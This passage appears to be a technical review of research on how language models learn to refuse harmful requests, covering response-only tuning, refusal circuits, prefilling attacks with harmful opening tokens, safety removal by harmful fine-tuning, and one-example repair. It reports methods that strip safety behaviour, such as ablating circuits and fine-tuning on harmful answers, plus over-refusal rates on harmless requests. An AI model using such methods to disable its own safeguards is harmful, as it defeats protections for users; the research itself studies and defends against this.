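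$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t})$$

A response-tuned model sees instructions only when people use it.

A model tuned only on responses, without the instructions that prompted them, still answers questions. Human raters found 97% of the answers from a response-tuned Llama 3.1 8B acceptable, compared with 99% for the model trained on complete instruction-response pairs and 5% for the untuned base model. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) independently reported the same kind of result. The base models must have learned from pretraining how questions and answers go together, and training on responses taught them to write in the form of an answer.

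To test refusals, An and colleagues trained models on 1,000 ordinary responses mixed with 100, 200 or 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, again without the requests. The table shows the results when the ordinary responses came from Alpaca. The middle columns give the share of unsafe requests the model refused, averaged over four test sets. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest requests it refused after training with 500 refusals.

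| Base model | Training text | No refusals | 100 | 200 | 500 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Responses only | 42% | 70% | 79% | 88% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Requests and responses | 32% | 86% | 92% | 92% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Responses only | 39% | 46% | 58% | 62% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Requests and responses | 38% | 82% | 88% | 91% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Responses only | 21% | 41% | 29% | 49% | 12% |
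| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Requests and responses | 20% | 85% | 88% | 89% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Responses only | 21% | 25% | 38% | 45% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Requests and responses | 19% | 79% | 84% | 90% | 34% |

With 500 refusals and no requests, every model refused unsafe requests far more often than harmless ones, even though a third of its training responses were refusals and nothing in the data showed when to use them. Bayes' rule offers a way to understand this. If $R$ is a refusal, $O$ any other answer and $x$ the request, then

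$$\log\frac{p(R \mid x)}{p(O \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x \mid R)}{p(x \mid O)} + \log\frac{p(R)}{p(O)}$$

The last term is the model's general tendency to refuse, which training on refusals raises equally for every request. The term before it depends on how much more often a request like $x$ comes before a refusal than before other answers. Response tuning contains no requests, so the model has to estimate that term from pretraining. A language model need not keep the two terms separate, but the formula does fit the increase in refusals of harmless requests. Response-tuned Gemma 2 9B refused 17% of the harmless requests when trained without refusals and 32% when trained with 500.

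Most of the refusals also stated a reason, such as not assisting with harm to animals, which revealed a good deal about the missing request. The experiment therefore shows that a model can match a stated policy to new requests, but not whether it could do the same with refusals that only apologize.

An and colleagues describe the refusal rates of the response-tuned models as approaching those of models trained on pairs, which is fair for Gemma 2 9B but overstates the results for the other three. When trained with 100 refusals paired with requests, all four models refused at least 79% of unsafe requests. With 500 refusals but no requests, three of the four refused only between 45% and 62%. Pretraining gives models a rough ability to recognize which requests call for a refusal, and a modest number of complete examples makes that ability much more reliable.

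### Superficial and deeper knowledge

These findings fit a broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which other researchers proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the original wording for not defining terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" exactly. Some supporters pointed to how little data later training needs and others to how few weights it has to change, and it was unclear whether they meant the same thing.

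Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, chose a definition that they could test. In a language model, a final matrix $W$ turns the last layer's activations $h$ into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze every layer of the Llama 2 base model and trained only a correction to that matrix, so that the scores became

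$$z = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to reproduce the token probabilities of Meta's chat version. Any gain in the corrected model had to come from choosing different words based on the same internal processing. They call what a model can gain this way superficial knowledge, and what requires changing the earlier layers deeper knowledge.

The superficial part was enough for safety. The correction cut the 7-billion-parameter base model's rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests from 66% to 0%, the same as the chat version's. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 80% to 0%. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the correction supplied only about half of the chat version's gain over the smaller base model. The base model scored 3.7%, the corrected one 14.0% and the chat version 23.0%. In one example, the corrected model set out a problem about the price of pastries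 properly but added the amounts wrongly.

The correction also made the model's predictions nearly identical to the chat version's over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, where the two had differed most. Some of the difference remained later in the answer.

The result supports the idea that base models already recognise harmful requests. Changing the final matrix can make a model refuse selectively only if $h$ already differs between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. A model that refused everything would also have scored 0% on AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, but the better mathematics scores rule out that explanation.

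A "superficial" change in this sense can still be large and hard to produce. The final matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million values, and the researchers trained the correction on the full output of a model that Meta had already made safe. Their experiment shows where the change can take place, but gives little evidence of how many examples are needed to produce it. The same study also tested a method that requires no training, a prompt called URIAL that other researchers had designed. The prompt shows the model a few sample conversations, one of them a refusal, and it cut the smaller model's rate from 66% to 7%.

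General examples had no such effect. After tuning on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instructions and responses, the smaller model's rate of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84%. The larger model's rate barely changed, from 80% to 82%. The rise in the smaller model somewhat supports the suspicion that training on completed tasks weakens whatever tendency to refuse a base model starts with.

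*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off the neurons that a model relied on most for reasoning. The model's reasoning became much worse, but it refused about as well as before. The paper concludes that refusal does not depend on real reasoning about harm. The result may show only that refusal does not need the multi-step reasoning those neurons support, since recognising that a request is about making a bomb may still take some understanding.

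### Training on refusals that come later

A model that relies on its opening words for safety may comply with a harmful request if it does not begin by refusing. Developers can reduce this risk by training the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals.

Qi and colleagues call these safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. Training raises

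$$\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

so the harmful words serve only as context, and the model does not learn to write them. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary safety example, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. The resulting text is odd, since it breaks off a set of instructions in mid-flow to say "I cannot fulfill your request", and for that reason people would be unlikely to write it unprompted.

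The team further trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 such examples, along with ordinary Alpaca instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. When an answer began with five harmful tokens, the original model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time, and the retrained model did so 2.8% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model also diverged from the base model much further into an answer than the original did. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, so it lost little general usefulness.

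Lyu and colleagues found that the position of the refusal in the training text, rather than extra safety training in itself, made most of the difference. They trained the same chat model on the same team's safety data in two ways, once with ordinary refusals and once with refusals placed later in the text. When an answer already began with 50 harmful tokens, the model trained on ordinary refusals still gave harmful content 80.4% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the one trained on late refusals.

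What the model trained on late refusals learned was still tied to the pattern in its training data. It failed 22.3% of the time when the harmful words appeared partway through a refusal instead of at the start. Training on examples of this kind reduced the failure rate to 3.4%.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) found that the chat versions of Llama 3 almost never refused once they had begun to answer. When the 8-billion-parameter version was given 800 disguised requests, 478 of its 480 refusals began within the first five tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter version, 441 of 443 did.

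Their method adds a second term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term works like a safety recovery example: it trains the model to switch once from harmful text to a refusal. The second trains the model to output "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. A single harmful answer of 200 tokens therefore gives the model 200 chances to learn the switch instead of one.

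The team trained base models on 60,000 general instructions and 3,000 harmful requests, and tested them with six kinds of disguised or manipulated requests. Compared with ordinary safety tuning, the method lowered Llama 3 70B's average harmfulness rate from 70.6% to 8.8%, while its average score on three tests of helpfulness went from 81.9 to 81.4. For a large Mistral model, the paper's text reports a fall from 79.1% to 8.7%, but the six rates it lists average 77.1% and 12.6%, which is still a large improvement. The gains were uneven. Llama 3 70B still gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests disguised as code and to 24% of those that another model had repeatedly reworded.

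The paper also compared its method with safety recovery examples on Llama 3 70B. In a test without the usual chat formatting, where the model treats a request as text to continue, 4% of answers were harmful with the new method and 25% with the recovery examples.

Other remedies don't change the weights. At every step of the answer, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did. When an answer to a harmful request began with four harmful tokens, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, but it requires running two models at once. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. Models from six families then refused nearly 100% of the time, even after thousands of tokens of harmful text. The marker contains no information about harm, so the models must still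 have been able to detect the harmful text. Ordinary safety training had made them refuse mainly at the start of an answer.

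## The parts of the network that safety examples change

A few hundred safety examples may also be enough because the network needs only a small internal change, and pretraining has already provided part of what it needs. Two papers from 2026 looked for this change, one in the network's units and the other in the update from training on a single refusal. Both concluded that very little has to change, but their evidence varies in strength.

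### Switching units off

*SafeEvo*, which found refusals in untuned models, also tried to locate the units that produce them. Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's activations separately. For activations $h$, the MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\phi(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\right]$$

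where $\phi$ is a fixed function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Every row of the three matrices produces one number. The researchers treat each row as a unit, and they switch a unit off by setting its number to zero.

They then search for a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to switch off. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the search lowers

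$$L(m) = L_{\text{refuse}}(m) + L_{\text{comply}}(1-m) + 0.05\,S(m)$$

The first term is the usual training loss on refusals when only the kept units are working. The second is the loss on harmful answers when only the other units are working. $S(m)$ grows with the share of units kept, which favours a small set. The second term also stops the search from keeping every unit, because none would be left to produce harmful answers.

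A list of zeros and ones has no slope, so training can't adjust it directly. Instead, each unit has a score $q$, which the formula $1/(1+e^{-q})$ turns into a value between 0 and 1. The network runs with this value rounded to 0 or 1, while the update uses the slope of the unrounded value. The researchers fitted the scores on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and stopped after 50 updates. Depending on the model, they kept the 7,677 to 10,376 units with the highest scores and called them a refusal circuit.

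These circuits contained under 1% of the units. On their own, they refused all the harmful requests tested from a different collection, BeaverTails. The complete models refused 48% (Llama 3 8B), 35% (Qwen 2.5 7B) and 16% (Mistral 7B v0.1), and the models without their circuits refused none. According to the appendix, this test used 50 requests, so the circuits' true refusal rate could be as low as 93%. The appendix also lists the Mistral model as the instruction-tuned version, so only the Llama and Qwen results are clearly about base models.

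The researchers next removed the circuits and measured harmful answers to 159 HarmBench requests. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from each matrix.

| Model | Unchanged | Circuit removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 42% | 88% | 35% |

Removing the circuit also cut explicit refusals to below 1% in all three models. Removing random units did not make Llama or Mistral much more harmful, so their circuits evidently contain units that matter for refusing. The Qwen result is less clear, because removing random units raised harmfulness by more than half as much as removing the circuit did. Each model was also tested with only one random selection of units, and another selection might have done more or less damage.

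### Whether the circuit can tell requests apart

A circuit that refuses every harmful request may also refuse harmless ones. *SafeEvo* does not show whether its circuits do this, because it used only harmful requests both to search for the circuits and to test them. A circuit that refused everything, even a request for a cake recipe, would not have been penalized in the search and would still have scored 100% on the test.

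*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows how to test for this. They trained chat models to refuse any request containing a secret phrase, then searched for the circuit behind this behaviour, penalising refusals of requests without the phrase. The isolated circuit refused 100% of requests with the phrase and almost none of the others. When they isolated a circuit for ordinary safety, however, they reported only how it handled harmful requests.

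A low harmfulness rate is even weaker evidence than a high refusal rate, because a broken network also gives no harmful answers. In one variant of their method, Yu and colleagues reduced the secret phrase's success rate to 0%, but the model's accuracy on mathematics problems also fell from 72% to 0%. They attributed the apparent improvement to the model's collapse.

The 1% figure counts only MLP units, because *SafeEvo* masked only those and left all the attention parts working. The isolated circuit could therefore still use everything the model had learned about which earlier words matter.

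A mask search can also create an ability instead of finding one. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) showed that large networks with random weights contain smaller networks that perform well on image recognition. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) showed the same for translation. Its masked random network, with a pretrained embedding layer to turn words into numbers, reached 98% of a small trained model's score. Choosing which units to keep is therefore a form of training, so *Break It Down* (2023) repeated its mask search on randomly initialised models as a control.

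The removal test avoids much of this problem because it leaves over 99% of the units intact, and removing random units shows how much general damage to expect. The test supports the claim that refusals in untuned models depend on a small set of MLP units. The isolation test adds little evidence until someone repeats it with harmless requests.

### Why repeated searches disagree

When the researchers ran the search several times on the same model, the circuits differed. They measured the overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index,

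$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which divides the number of units in both circuits by the number in either. The average was 0.26. If two circuits are the same size, the share of each one's units that also appear in the other is $2J/(1+J)$, or about 41%. Two random selections of 1% of the units would have an index of only about 0.005. The searches therefore agreed about fifty times more than chance would predict, but still disagreed about most units.

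*SafeEvo* concludes that the model has several circuits for refusing. This is hard to reconcile with the removal test, in which refusals almost disappeared. If the model had several complete circuits, the others should still have produced refusals after one was removed. The circuits may share a core that they all need. Or the search may have picked units whose removal disables refusing elsewhere in the network, since it rewarded compliance from the units left behind.

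Disagreement of this kind is common in circuit research. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit and found many that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two standard search methods on language models. For the same task, the two methods found circuits of individual neurons that overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.16. Even so, removing a task's circuit harmed that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. A set of units can therefore matter for a behaviour without being the only set that does.

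The disagreement also makes it hard to say whether safety tuning strengthens a circuit that pretraining has already built. The researchers extracted a new circuit at each of 20 checkpoints during the safety tuning of Llama 3 8B. The overlap between circuits from consecutive checkpoints fell gradually from 98% to 78%, and the base model's circuit overlapped by about 60% with those found after several rounds of tuning. However, each search started from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint, which would keep the results similar even if the model no longer relied on the same units.

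### Training only the circuit

If refusing depends on a few units, changing only those units should be enough to make a model safer. *SafeEvo* tested this with the low-rank correction that Bianchi and colleagues had used, restricted by the mask:

$$W' = W + MBA$$

Here $M$ is a matrix that sets every row outside the circuit to zero, so only the circuit's units change. The researchers compared this with training an equal number of randomly chosen MLP units, and with an ordinary low-rank correction to all the MLP and attention matrices. The table shows results after training on refusals. The last column gives accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

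| Model | Part trained | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 50.3% | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit | 5.7% | 1.6% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Random units | 18.9% | 2.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | All matrices | 17.0% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 34.0% | 5.2% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Circuit | 6.9% | 6.8% | 83.2% |
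| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random units | 20.8% | 5.6% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All matrices | 0.6% | 28.4% | 80.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (instruct) | None | 39.6% | 0.8% | 33.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (instruct) | Circuit | 2.5% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (instruct) | Random units | 9.4% | 5.2% | 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (instruct) | All matrices | 0.6% | 7.6% | 30.6% |

Training the circuit reduced harmfulness more than training random units did. Averaged over four runs per model, the harmfulness rate for Llama was 5.5% after training the circuit and 20.3% after training random units. The corresponding rates were 11.3% and 19.8% for Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% for Mistral. Training random units still achieved about 60% to 80% of the reduction that training the circuit did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a small change is enough than that the change has to happen in particular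 units.

Training the circuit also led to few refusals of harmless requests, but part of the reason may be that the models learned to treat fewer kinds of request as harmful. Llama refused the fewest harmless questions after its circuit was trained, and it barely became safer on XSTest's unsafe questions, which resemble the harmless ones. It gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the unsafe questions before training, 62.0% after training the circuit and 50.5% after training all the matrices.

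The safety training involved few units but many examples. The refusals came from a set of nearly 5,000 requests, and the models went through the training data 16 times.

### Restoring safety with one refusal

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of safety examples to one. They damaged chat models that already had safety training by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then trained each damaged model for ten epochs on a single pair, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences.

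| Model | Before damage | After damage | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The percentages are the share of HEx-PHI requests that the models answered harmfully. The models recovered almost equally well whether they had been damaged with 100 harmful examples or 1,000. They also kept the skills they had learned during the harmful fine-tuning. Llama, which was fine-tuned on database queries mixed with harmful examples, scored 97.3% on the query task before the repair and 97.1% after it.

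Some safety examples worked better than others. A damaged Llama 2 7B chat model had a harmfulness rate of 95.2%. Refusals of general requests, such as how to cause damage, lowered the rate to 0.3% or less. A refusal about malware lowered it to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. Each of these last two removed most of the harmfulness, although it covered only one subject.

The single example also depended on earlier safety work. An algorithm picked it from 256 candidates, whose refusals came from Llama 2's chat version. The algorithm selected for bringing the damaged model's responses to harmful requests close to those of the original, safe model. A developer starting from a base model has no earlier safe version to use as a target.

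More importantly, the experiment tested recovery, since all the models had learned to refuse before the researchers damaged them. The 100 harmful examples may have suppressed that training without erasing it, in which case one refusal could be enough to bring it back. The results do not show that one refusal would make a base model safe, and the Mistral result gives some reason to doubt it. Mistral's chat version was much less safe than Llama's to begin with, and after a single refusal it still answered about one harmful request in six. This rate was lower than its original one after every kind of damage in the study, so the refusal did a little more than restore earlier behaviour.

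### The shape of the update

To explain why one example can do so much, Zhang and colleagues examined its gradient. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so it shows how training will change the model. For one weight matrix it is a matrix $G$ of the same size, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple patterns:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

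Each pattern combines an input direction $v_i$ with an output direction $u_i$, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The share of the gradient's energy in the $k$ strongest patterns is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}$$

For example, if the singular values were 6, 2 and 1, the first pattern would hold 36/41, or 88%, of the energy. A matrix is low-rank if it needs only a few patterns. A large matrix in these models could have thousands of patterns, but the 20 strongest held 86% of the energy in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen.

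This concentration may have little to do with safety. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of $T$ patterns, one for each token:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t h_t^\top$$

where $h_t$ is the matrix's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to its output. The rank therefore cannot exceed the number of tokens, and the safety example is only a few sentences long. A cake recipe of the same length would face the same limit. The paper gives no figures for ordinary examples, so it does not show that refusals produce unusually simple gradients.

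The next measurement is more relevant to why one refusal can stand in for many. The researchers compared the output directions of one example's gradient, $U$, with those of the average gradient over the whole safety set, $\bar U$:

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^\top \bar U\rVert_F^2}{\min(\text{rank } U, \text{rank } \bar U)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top \bar U$. The ratio is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies within the span of the larger and 0 if the two sets are orthogonal. Across three general refusals and four models, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. Training on one refusal would therefore change the weights in much the same directions as training on many.

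These values are more impressive if few directions were compared, because less overlap is then expected by chance. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the overlap expected by chance as the number of directions in the larger set divided by the number of dimensions in the space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.005 for 20 directions and nearly 0.5 for 2,000. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many directions they kept, and they do not compare refusals with other kinds of text.

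Ponkshe and colleagues did make such a comparison, using five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions in the weight changes from safety training, then restricted later training to those directions. Training on mathematics was more effective in these directions than in random ones, but so was training on harmful answers. When the researchers removed these directions from an update that mixed both kinds of data, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together. Any training seems to have a strong effect in these directions. This conflicts with the view of Zhang and colleagues that safety has its own small set of directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful training. Opposite directions lie on the same lines, so safety and harmful updates would overlap strongly if that view were right. But their overlap was never the highest among the pairs of updates that Ponkshe and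 colleagues compared.

A small change can still be enough even if its directions are not specific to safety. Zhang and colleagues added only the strongest patterns of the refusal's gradient to the damaged models' weights. They report that 20 patterns restored safety, although their appendix reports near-complete recovery at 50. When they scaled the change up too far, a repaired Llama 2 model began to refuse harmless requests. The added patterns therefore seem to make the model more likely to refuse in general, and its existing knowledge has to determine which requests it refuses.

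### Why the repair is fast

Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs. Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that the number of training steps need not grow with the size of the model. It rests on two main assumptions about the loss $L$. One concerns its curvature, which a matrix $H$ bounds from above near the current weights. The largest eigenvalue of $H$, which measures the steepest curvature, is at most $\ell$, and its effective rank (the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest) is at most $r$. The other is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

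$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(L(\theta) - L^*)$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $\mu$ is a positive constant. It means that the slope can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum, so training cannot get stuck on a plateau. With a step size of $1/(\ell r)$, training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after at most about

$$\frac{\ell r}{\mu}\log\frac{L(\theta_0)-L^*}{\varepsilon}$$

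steps. The number of weights does not appear in this formula.

The result would not depend on the number of weights even without the low rank, however. The proof uses $\ell r\lVert g\rVert^2$ as an upper limit on $g^\top H g$, where $g$ is the gradient. The smaller limit $\ell\lVert g\rVert^2$ always holds, because $\ell$ bounds the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Using it gives the textbook result, which contains neither $r$ nor the number of weights and guarantees faster training. The result depends instead on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which the paper assumes without testing whether it holds for these models. The proof also covers only the loss on the training example, so it doesn't show whether a model that quickly learns one refusal will refuse other requests.

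### Refusing without the heads used for reasoning

If a small change can turn refusal on, the model must recognise harmful requests through a separate mechanism that the change leaves in place. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* damaged a model's reasoning by switching off what it calls "neurons", which are attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. The model still refused harmful requests, which suggests that recognising them takes little reasoning.

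To choose the heads, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the output of each one. One set of probes classified requests as harmful or harmless, and their accuracy was close to 100% even in the earliest layers. The other set classified answers to common-sense questions as right or wrong. In the first 11 layers of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, their accuracy was near the 50% expected from guessing, and it passed 60% only in later layers. The researchers then switched off the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose probes were most accurate on the common-sense task.

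| Model | Common-sense accuracy, before and after | Safe answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% → 24% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% → 33% | 99.6% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% → 33% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

These chat models did not need the removed heads to answer safely, but it is less certain that the heads were specialised for reasoning. Most of the probes in those layers were barely better than guessing, so the ranking may have been partly random. The researchers report no comparison with other heads, and removing any tenth of the early heads might have had a similar effect on common sense. The safety figures also cover the same mix of harmful and harmless requests as the probes. A refusal counts as safe for either kind, so a damaged model that refused more often would still have scored well.

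The probes' near-perfect accuracy may overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmless examples came from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions people typed into a search engine, while many of the harmful ones were instructions to do something criminal. A probe could tell the two apart by subject or sentence form, so requests that differ only in intent would be a harder test.

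These results and the small size of the repairs suggest that models refuse direct requests through a fairly simple process. The early layers detect features that usually indicate harm, and training strengthens the link between those features and a refusal. A disguised request may hide the features, and a model might then need a kind of reasoning that these refusals did not require.

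## How many safety examples are needed, and of what kind

If refusing takes only a small change inside a model, a small number of examples may be enough to produce it. In most experiments, a few hundred to about a thousand safety examples removed most of the harmful answers to direct requests. But other studies put the number needed at 13,000 or 60,000, and in one experiment a mixture of public safety datasets brought no improvement on direct requests. Much of this disagreement is explained by differences in the studies' aims, training methods and starting models.

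### The marginal effect

Let $h(n)$ be a model's harmfulness rate after training that includes $n$ safety examples. The marginal effect of the next $k$ examples is

$$h(n) - h(n+k)$$

It is positive if the new examples make the model safer and negative if they make it more harmful. When we add up the effects of successive batches, everything cancels except the first rate and the last:

$$[h(0)-h(k)] + [h(k)-h(2k)] + \dots + [h(N-k)-h(N)] = h(0)-h(N) \le h(0)$$

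A rate cannot fall below zero, so the total gain can never exceed the baseline.

LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca alone had a baseline of 88% unsafe answers. Suppose 500 safety examples cut this to 5%, a figure invented here because Bianchi and colleagues gave no count of unsafe answers after safety tuning. That is a drop of 83 points, or about 0.17 points per example. In a model that starts at 2.5%, the same 500 examples can cut the rate by at most 2.5 points, or 0.005 points each. The examples would look about 33 times more valuable in the first model, even if they taught both models equally well.

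An average over 500 examples also doesn't show which of them made the model safer. Suppose each batch of examples lowers the log-odds of a harmful answer by 1. A model that gives harmful answers 88% of the time then falls to 73% after the first batch and 50% after the second. The second fall is larger (23 points against 15), although both batches change the model by the same amount. A model that starts at 2.5% falls only to 0.9% after one batch. Percentage points are also a poor measure of damage, because a fall of 1.6 points still means 16,000 fewer harmful answers if people send the model a million harmful requests.

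### From 600 to 1,800 examples

Training the same model several times with different amounts of safety data is a direct way to measure the effect of adding more. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, published in November 2026, did this with Llama 3.1 8B after tuning it on Alpaca. The safety examples came from TRIDENT-Edge, a synthetic collection of about 19,000 harmful requests with safe responses. The researchers tested each model on 2,000 other requests from the same collection and used a classifier to judge the responses.

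| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Fall per 100 examples since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | – |
| 800 | 1.85% | 0.450 points |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 0.425 points |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 0.075 points |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 0.025 points |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 0.050 points |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 0 |

Each additional hundred examples lowered the rate by about 0.44 points between 600 and 1,000 examples, but by only about 0.04 points between 1,000 and 1,800. The researchers concluded that the model had essentially converged by 1,000 examples.

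The early fall in unsafe answers is unlikely to be chance. Out of 2,000 answers, 55 were unsafe with 600 safety examples and 20 with 1,000, and the 95% intervals for those rates (2.1% to 3.6%, and 0.65% to 1.5%) do not overlap. The later fall, from 20 unsafe answers to 14, could easily be chance. The curve may also flatten because the judge wrongly flags some safe answers, which more training would not fix. The training and test requests came from the same collection, so the rates are probably lower than they would be on unfamiliar requests.

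The curve starts at 600 examples, and the paper gives no rate for zero, so the largest part of the fall is missing. The nearest substitute is the 27.4% mentioned earlier, the same model's average on six other sets of requests after training only on harmless requests that sound dangerous. If its rate on the TRIDENT-Edge requests started out similar, the first 600 examples lowered it by about 25 points, or 4 points per hundred examples. This estimate is rough because the requests differ, but even a baseline of 10% would mean a fall of 1.2 points per hundred, well above the 0.44 points per hundred that followed.

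### Choosing examples by the features they activate

The same researchers wanted a small set of safety examples that covered as many kinds of harm as possible. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Theirs converted the 4,096 activations at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B into 131,072 numbers, about 50 of them nonzero for any one token. Each position in the list is called a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or legal loopholes.

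To find the features related to safety, the researchers compared how often each one was active in harmful requests and in ordinary Alpaca instructions. If $p_j$ is the share of harmful requests that activate feature $j$, and $q_j$ the share of Alpaca instructions that do, then

$$\text{score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - \log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}$$

They also added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They counted every feature with a positive score as safety-related, which gave 54,390 for TRIDENT-Edge. This definition is loose, since the 50 highest-scoring features include one for pedicures as well as ones for torture and self-harm.

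They then built the set one request at a time, always taking the request with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{safety features not yet covered}}{\text{words in the request}}$$

Long requests activate more features because they contain more words, so without the division the method would fill the set with them. A 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th, while a 212-word request that kept returning to the justification of violent protests ranked 18,773rd.

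To see whether this helped, the researchers used several methods to pick 1,200 examples from a sister collection, TRIDENT-Core, and trained the Alpaca-tuned Llama model on each selection. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on two public tests, S-Eval and SALAD-Bench.

| How the 1,200 examples were chosen | Direct, S-Eval | Direct, SALAD-Bench | Disguised, S-Eval | Disguised, SALAD-Bench |
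|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.0% | 3.5% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| To cover few features | 6.8% | 2.3% | 26.4% | 21.8% |
| To cover many features | 9.3% | 4.4% | 16.9% | 11.8% |
| To cover many features per word | 6.4% | 2.2% | 17.3% | 10.0% |

Choosing examples for good coverage per word halved the SALAD-Bench rate on disguised requests compared with random selection. On direct requests, deliberately poor coverage worked better than random selection and almost as well as the best method, so it hardly seems to matter which 1,200 harmful requests a developer picks for those. The paper presents the poor-coverage results as evidence that coverage matters, but they support that only for disguised requests.

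The finished dataset, Less is Safer, has 2,400 examples. Half are harmful requests from TRIDENT-Edge chosen in this way, and half are harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers compared it with three much larger collections and with a random sample of 2,400 examples from each. These are the average rates of unsafe answers over six sets of requests.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B after Alpaca | Qwen3.5 9B base |
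|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 at random | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core, 2,400 at random | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| WildJailbreak, 2,400 at random | 17.7% | 10.2% |
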